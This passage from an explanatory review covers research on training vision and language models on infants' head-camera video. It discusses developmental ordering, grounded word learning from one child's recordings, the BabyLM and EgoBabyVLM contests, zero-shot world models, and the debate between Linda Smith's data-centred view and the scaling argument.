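| Reversed | 10.1% | 17.7% | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| Random ages | 11.7% | 20.7% | 12.5% | 22.8% |
| Adult video first | 10.5% | 19.1% | 12.3% | 21.7% |

Models trained on the video in developmental order did best, and those trained on the same video in reverse order did worst, with a final gap of 3 to 4 percentage points. Developmental order beat a random mixture by only 1.1 and 1.4 points, and with three runs per condition, that advantage is far from certain. The comparison with a random mixture matters most to engineers, because they usually shuffle their data.

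The scores after the first stage suggest that the effect comes from the youngest infants' video, which produced clear gains straight away, while a model that had seen only the oldest infants' video did no better than an untrained one. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to the youngest infants' views being simple and changing slowly. In a separate analysis, 12 basic patterns of moving edges accounted for 95% of the variation in small patches of the youngest infants' video, compared with 33 patterns for the oldest infants' video.

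To test the explanation, the team made the age groups more alike. They removed differences in speed by building each clip from a single repeated frame. They removed differences in visual clutter by choosing frames in which about 6% of the pixels lay on an edge. Either change greatly reduced the gap between developmental and reversed order. So the benefit seems to come from starting with slow, simple images rather than from anything more specific to infancy, such as seeing faces before objects. If so, an engineer could get much of the benefit by starting with any slow, uncluttered video.

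Developmental order also helped two other self-supervised methods, but by less. The advantage shrank with longer training, as the model trained in reverse order caught up once it had spent enough time on the youngest infants' video. It also depended on the optimiser, the rule for how far to adjust each number in the network. The main experiments used the simplest rule. With AdamW, a more elaborate one that Yu and colleagues used for their toddler models, the two orders led to similar scores on a toy-recognition test, so a better optimiser can provide much of the benefit of a good order. Sheybani and colleagues suggest that AdamW handles difficult data better, and leave open which rule is closer to human learning.

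*ModelVsBaby*, the Indiana University laboratory's summary of its research, suggests more broadly that people building more human-like vision systems should think about when a model sees its data as well as which data it sees. The experiment supports this for short training with a simple optimiser, but it is weaker evidence about large models, which train for far longer.

### Later tests of ordered training

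A 2025 study found gains from a different kind of developmental order. Its training scheme, CATDiet, imitates how an infant's eyesight matures by using videos of objects that start grey and blurred and gradually gain colour and sharpness. Models trained this way recognised objects more robustly, for instance when the test images were corrupted. A second scheme, CombDiet, starts with CATDiet and then switches to standard training. It outperformed standard self-supervised training on recognising objects and judging depth, including when the training video came from infants' head cameras.

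Ordered training has helped less with language. CLIMB (2023) was an entry in BabyLM, a contest to train language models on roughly the amount of text a child might encounter. It tried starting with a limited vocabulary, ordering the text from easier to harder, and starting with a simpler prediction task. None of these consistently beat the same model trained without a curriculum, although some tests showed small gains. Work from 2026 likewise found that age-ordered and shuffled training performed alike.

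These results may conflict less than they appear to, because "order" means something different in each. CATDiet changes the quality of the image but not its subject. A blurred picture hides fine texture, so the network has to rely on overall shape, and it could keep doing so after the picture sharpens. Sheybani and colleagues changed which scenes the network saw, and their control experiments point to speed and clutter as the reason the order mattered. Text has no obvious counterpart to either kind of change. A short sentence with common words may be easier for a person to read, but a network may not learn more from it at the start.

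The tests differ as well. A preference for shape should help most with corrupted images, so a benchmark of clean photographs or grammatical sentences might not reveal the benefit. The length of training also matters, since an early advantage matters less if other models have time to catch up. Smith uses the cataract example to make a stronger claim, that early experience has effects which later experience cannot undo. If a model without the early advantage eventually reaches the same score, that is evidence against the claim for networks, though it may still be true of children.

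## Learning words from little data, and the argument from scale

The networks trained on SAYCam video learned to recognise things but did not learn their names. A child also has to connect words to the things they refer to, which researchers call grounding, and does this with far less language than a language model is trained on. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated in the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, on which Smith was the other guest, that a five-year-old has heard perhaps 60 million words. The latest language models at the time had been trained on more than 10 trillion, over 160,000 times as many.

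### One child's sights and sounds

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much grounding a general-purpose network could learn from SAYCam recordings of one child, S. They used 61 hours of video, recorded when S was 6 to 25 months old, which covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. From the video they took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and they paired each utterance with frames from around the same moment. The training data did not indicate which object an utterance referred to, or whether it referred to anything in view.

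One part of the model turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar when they did not. Write *v*ᵢ for the list from frame *i* and *u*ⱼ for the list from utterance *j*. For each frame in a batch, training pushes this fraction towards 1:

exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ/*τ*)

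The product *v*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ is large when the lists are similar, and *τ* is a constant that controls how much small differences count. The fraction is close to 1 when a frame resembles its own utterance much more than any other utterance in the batch. Training does the same from utterances to frames.

A learner who hears "ball" once, with a ball, a rug and a hand in view, can't tell which of them the word refers to. But over many uses of the word, a ball will be in view more consistently than the other things. Psychologists call learning from this pattern cross-situational learning. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) describes the model as a neural-network version of it and cites a 2007 paper by Chen Yu and Smith for the idea. The 2024 study cites six works that Smith co-wrote. Smith influenced both the choice of data and the account of how children learn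 in this research, but the training method comes from machine learning.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four images and counted how often it picked the right image, so guessing would score 25%. On frames from S's own video, covering 22 common things such as cribs, cars and stairs, it scored 61.6%. A version trained with the utterances shuffled among the frames scored 26.7%, so the model had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only slightly higher, at 66.7%.

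The gap was much wider with unfamiliar photographs. On 64 kinds of object, each shown alone on a white background, the child-trained model scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. Some of the model's errors came from the peculiarities of one child's life. People around S mostly said "hand" when S was playing with sand, so the model linked the word with sand.

In a commentary for *Nature*, *Can lessons from infants solve the problems of data-greedy AI?* (2024), Smith took the result as a sign that training on sights and words together is powerful, and that everyday experience contains patterns machines might exploit. She was more cautious about what it reveals about children, telling *Scientific American* that the study was "an elegant demonstration" but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language.

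Vong and colleagues showed that a network can learn some words from one child's experience. They did not compare S's video with an equal amount of video of another kind, so their study does not show that such experience is especially good for learning words. They suggest that S's actions, attention and social life helped the model by shaping what the camera recorded. Smith would agree, but the experiment does not test this.

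Vong and Lake then repeated the work with all three SAYCam children, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. They tested each child's models on 41 kinds of thing filmed in that child's own surroundings. The best models scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A, while guessing would again score 25%. The original finding therefore does not depend on one child. Vong and Lake suspect that the models did worst with A's video because A's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view.

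More video of the same child helped only a little. When Vong and Lake trained on all of S's transcribed video, about three and a half times as much as before, accuracy on the original 22 things rose from 56.9% to 63.2%.

### Contests with child-sized data

BabyLM limits entrants to between 10 million and 100 million words of training data, which brings the amount of language closer to what a child receives. Smith's argument is mainly about how experience is organised, so the contest overlaps with her work only loosely.

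In May 2026, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer contest, to build models that learn language from children's own recordings. The recordings come from BabyView, a collection that Frank helped to create, whose 2025.1 release has more than 860 hours of video from over 30 children. Most of the EgoBabyVLM team works at Meta, and Frank is a co-author. Entrants may train only on BabyView, with no other images, video, text or audio, even to prepare one component of a model in advance.

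Lin and colleagues measured how well the speech in BabyView matches the scene. They used CLIP to rate the similarity between each utterance and its accompanying frame, then shuffled the utterances and rated the mismatched pairs the same way. The alignment score compares the two sets of ratings. It is 0 if real pairs are rated no differently from random ones, and 1 if the two sets do not overlap.

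They then trained two kinds of model on similar amounts of data from four sources. One learns by matching images with text, much like the model of Vong and colleagues, and the other by writing captions. The test covers nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Alignment score | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
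| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Egocentric video from adults | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Images with curated captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

With BabyView, neither model did much better than chance. To test whether poor alignment was the cause, Lin and colleagues shuffled some or all of the curated captions. The matching model's accuracy fell to 61.2% with three quarters of the captions shuffled, and to 48.8% with all of them shuffled. Mismatched words do harm learning, but the model still did quite well when only a quarter of its captions were right. Children's video must therefore either have words that match even less often or be hard to learn from in other ways too.

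These scores look much worse than those of Vong and colleagues, but the tests differ. Vong and colleagues got their best result with common things in one child's surroundings. Lin and colleagues used computer-generated pictures, including cartoons, and words that ranged from common to rare in the training data.

The alignment score also covers only what is in view when someone speaks, whereas Clerkin and Smith proposed that a name attaches to a memory built up over many meals. Lin and colleagues accept that pairing speech with single frames may miss such connections. They expect progress to require models that track what people are talking about over longer periods.

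The paper also recommends connecting language to actions and their effects, citing Smith and Gasser's six lessons. It cites Smith's head-camera study of faces and hands too. Smith's influence on the contest is therefore documented, but in the background and the suggestions for future work, not in the rules or the baseline models.

### Learning to see without learning names

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more out of BabyView by leaving language aside. Their Zero-shot World Model receives one frame of video and 10% of the small square patches that make up a second frame, recorded a fraction of a second later. It has to predict the whole of the second frame. With *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the two frames and Ψ for the network, training minimises the average of

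‖*f*₂ − Ψ(*f*₁, 10% of *f*₂)‖²

The first frame shows what everything looks like, but only the patches from the second frame show what has moved. To predict well, the network has to infer the movement from these few patches and apply it to the rest of the scene.

Aw and colleagues then use the trained network to answer questions about a scene by making a small change to its input and comparing the predictions with and without the change. They track a point by marking it in the first frame and finding where the mark appears in the predicted second frame. They judge depth by tracking points between the left and right images of a stereo pair, in which nearer things shift further. They find an object's outline by moving one small patch of it and seeing what else moves in the prediction.

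"Zero-shot" means the model does these tasks without labelled examples or further training. It still needs a procedure for each task, which Aw and colleagues wrote themselves. They suggest that evolution may have supplied children with something similar.

The table gives results for the smaller of their two models, which has 170 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The last column gives results for the best comparison model trained on labelled data.

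| Task | 868 hours of BabyView | About 7,000 hours of varied video | Best model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames | 61.6% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is further away | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Outlining objects (1 is a perfect overlap) | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.622 |

The BabyView model nearly matched the best labelled model at tracking points, though each model received only two frames, and a tracking program that uses the whole video scored 74.5%. The BabyView model also scored close to 100% in most categories of a simple physics test, which covered questions such as whether pushing one object into another moves the second. The test was lenient because it counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than to the starting frame.

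Training on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age, gave similar results on most tasks. Aw and colleagues also trained models on a single pass through this child's video in order of age, shuffling the clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. These models performed about as well as the one trained without the age order. The method can therefore learn from experience roughly as it arrives, which many networks do poorly because new training overwrites what they learned earlier.

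However, age order did not improve the results. This is evidence against a general benefit from developmental order, but it does little to contradict the finding of Sheybani and colleagues, because the benefit in their experiment came from video of infants aged 2 to 4 months, and the recordings of this child began at 9 months.

The Zero-shot World Model does not learn the names of objects, or even categories such as "cup" and "dog", so its success does not solve the problem EgoBabyVLM poses. Aw and colleagues cite three studies that Smith co-wrote, mainly to explain how badly existing methods learn from children's video and why. One reason they give is the limited variety of what children see, though Smith regards much the same repetition as an advantage.

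### The case for scale

According to the scaling argument, more data, larger models and more computation make human-inspired training structure unnecessary. Its best-known statement is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In Aw and colleagues' summary, Sutton argues that effective learning machines do not need complex assumptions built in by hand.

The strongest version of the argument is that children learn well from little data, but engineers need not copy them. A child has only one home and a few years in which to learn to talk, while an engineer can collect more data. If the benefit of a careful training order shrinks as training continues, collecting more data may be a better use of effort than ordering it carefully.

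Some of the best evidence for scale comes from researchers who study children. Frank said on the podcast that models with relatively little built-in structure had learned to produce grammatical sentences from large amounts of text, and he called the arguments that this was impossible "fundamentally wrong". In tests by Lin and colleagues, models trained on web-scale data scored between 78.8% and 93.4%, far above any model trained on BabyView. Other large models generated and filtered the test pictures, which may have inflated these scores, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

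Aw and colleagues also showed that varied data can help. When they enlarged their model to a billion parameters, its score for outlining objects barely changed on BabyView, from 0.496 to 0.500, but rose from 0.522 to 0.610 on the larger and more varied collection.

Estimates of how much experience a network needs have also come to support the argument from scale. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that matching people on ImageNet would take between a million and a billion years of experience, which suggested that the networks lacked something important. But the estimate came from increasing the amount of data while keeping the models and images fairly small.

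Orhan later increased all three together in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) and reached a very different conclusion, that generic networks could match people in accuracy and robustness with less visual experience than a person has. This is a projection, but it weakens the case for building special learning machinery. It has less bearing on Smith's claim about data, because it assumes the network learns from human-like visual experience.

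The shape bias could, in principle, settle part of the dispute. If a large model trained on ordinary web images developed a shape bias as strong as a two-year-old's, infant-like training could not be necessary for the bias. Vong and colleagues allow that such biases may emerge from training without being built in. But they cite a 2019 study which found that networks trained on ImageNet relied on texture, and that strengthening their shape bias made them more accurate and robust. Training on a million labelled photographs was not enough to give those networks a strong shape bias, though much larger models may behave differently.

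Advocates of scale accept that children need less data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the difference a puzzle in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, since models train on trillions of words, more than any person encounters. He answered that a model starts from scratch, so its training falls somewhere between a person's learning and human evolution. On this view, a child needs less data because evolution has already supplied some of what a model has to learn. Amodei was discussing human learning in general, not replying to Smith.

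### Smith's reply and a middle position

Smith also appeals to evolution, but argues that it shaped the data children learn from. On the podcast, she said that children's training data had been "curated by evolution", whereas the builders of large models "just scrape everything". She considers data the biggest weakness of current AI. She would prefer data that come directly from the world through several senses, in developmental order, and ideally through the learner's own actions.

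Smith and Sutton disagree less than this may suggest, because both are sceptical of built-in knowledge. Smith said that she began putting cameras on babies because she doubted prominent theorists' claim that language could not be learned and must be pre-wired. She disagrees with the scaling argument about whether any data will do if there is enough of it.

Smith cites the experiments with infants' video in developmental order to support her view, but the small advantage over a random mixture is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The EgoBabyVLM results are a more direct problem, because the same models learned far more language from curated captions than from children's recordings. Frank warned on the podcast that babies' data seem to be harder for models, not easier. A child may see only one dog at home, and a model trained on that child's video fails to recognise other dogs.

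One possible answer is the cycle Smith described at NeurIPS, in which what a child knows shapes what the child sees next. A recording contains data that suited what the child knew at the time, but a model may need very different data. The experiments with SAYCam and BabyView cannot test this, because their models do not select their own data.

Aw and colleagues take a position between Sutton's and the view that children are born with rich knowledge of the world. They argue that scale is enough when data are abundant, but built-in structure is the right design when data are limited, as they are for a child. They add that evolution or an automated search could discover such structure, so using it does not necessarily contradict "The Bitter Lesson".

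Aw and colleagues place the structure in the learning method, not in the order or source of the data. When they kept the network and the BabyView video the same but hid 90% of both frames during training, instead of 90% of only the second, accuracy at judging depth fell from 94.2% to 71.8%. This poses a problem for Smith's view that data are the main weakness, because the network learned much more from the same recordings with a better method. It also suggests that researchers can improve models without collecting more data, which Aw and colleagues think matters most in fields such as robotics and medical imaging, where large labelled collections are not available.
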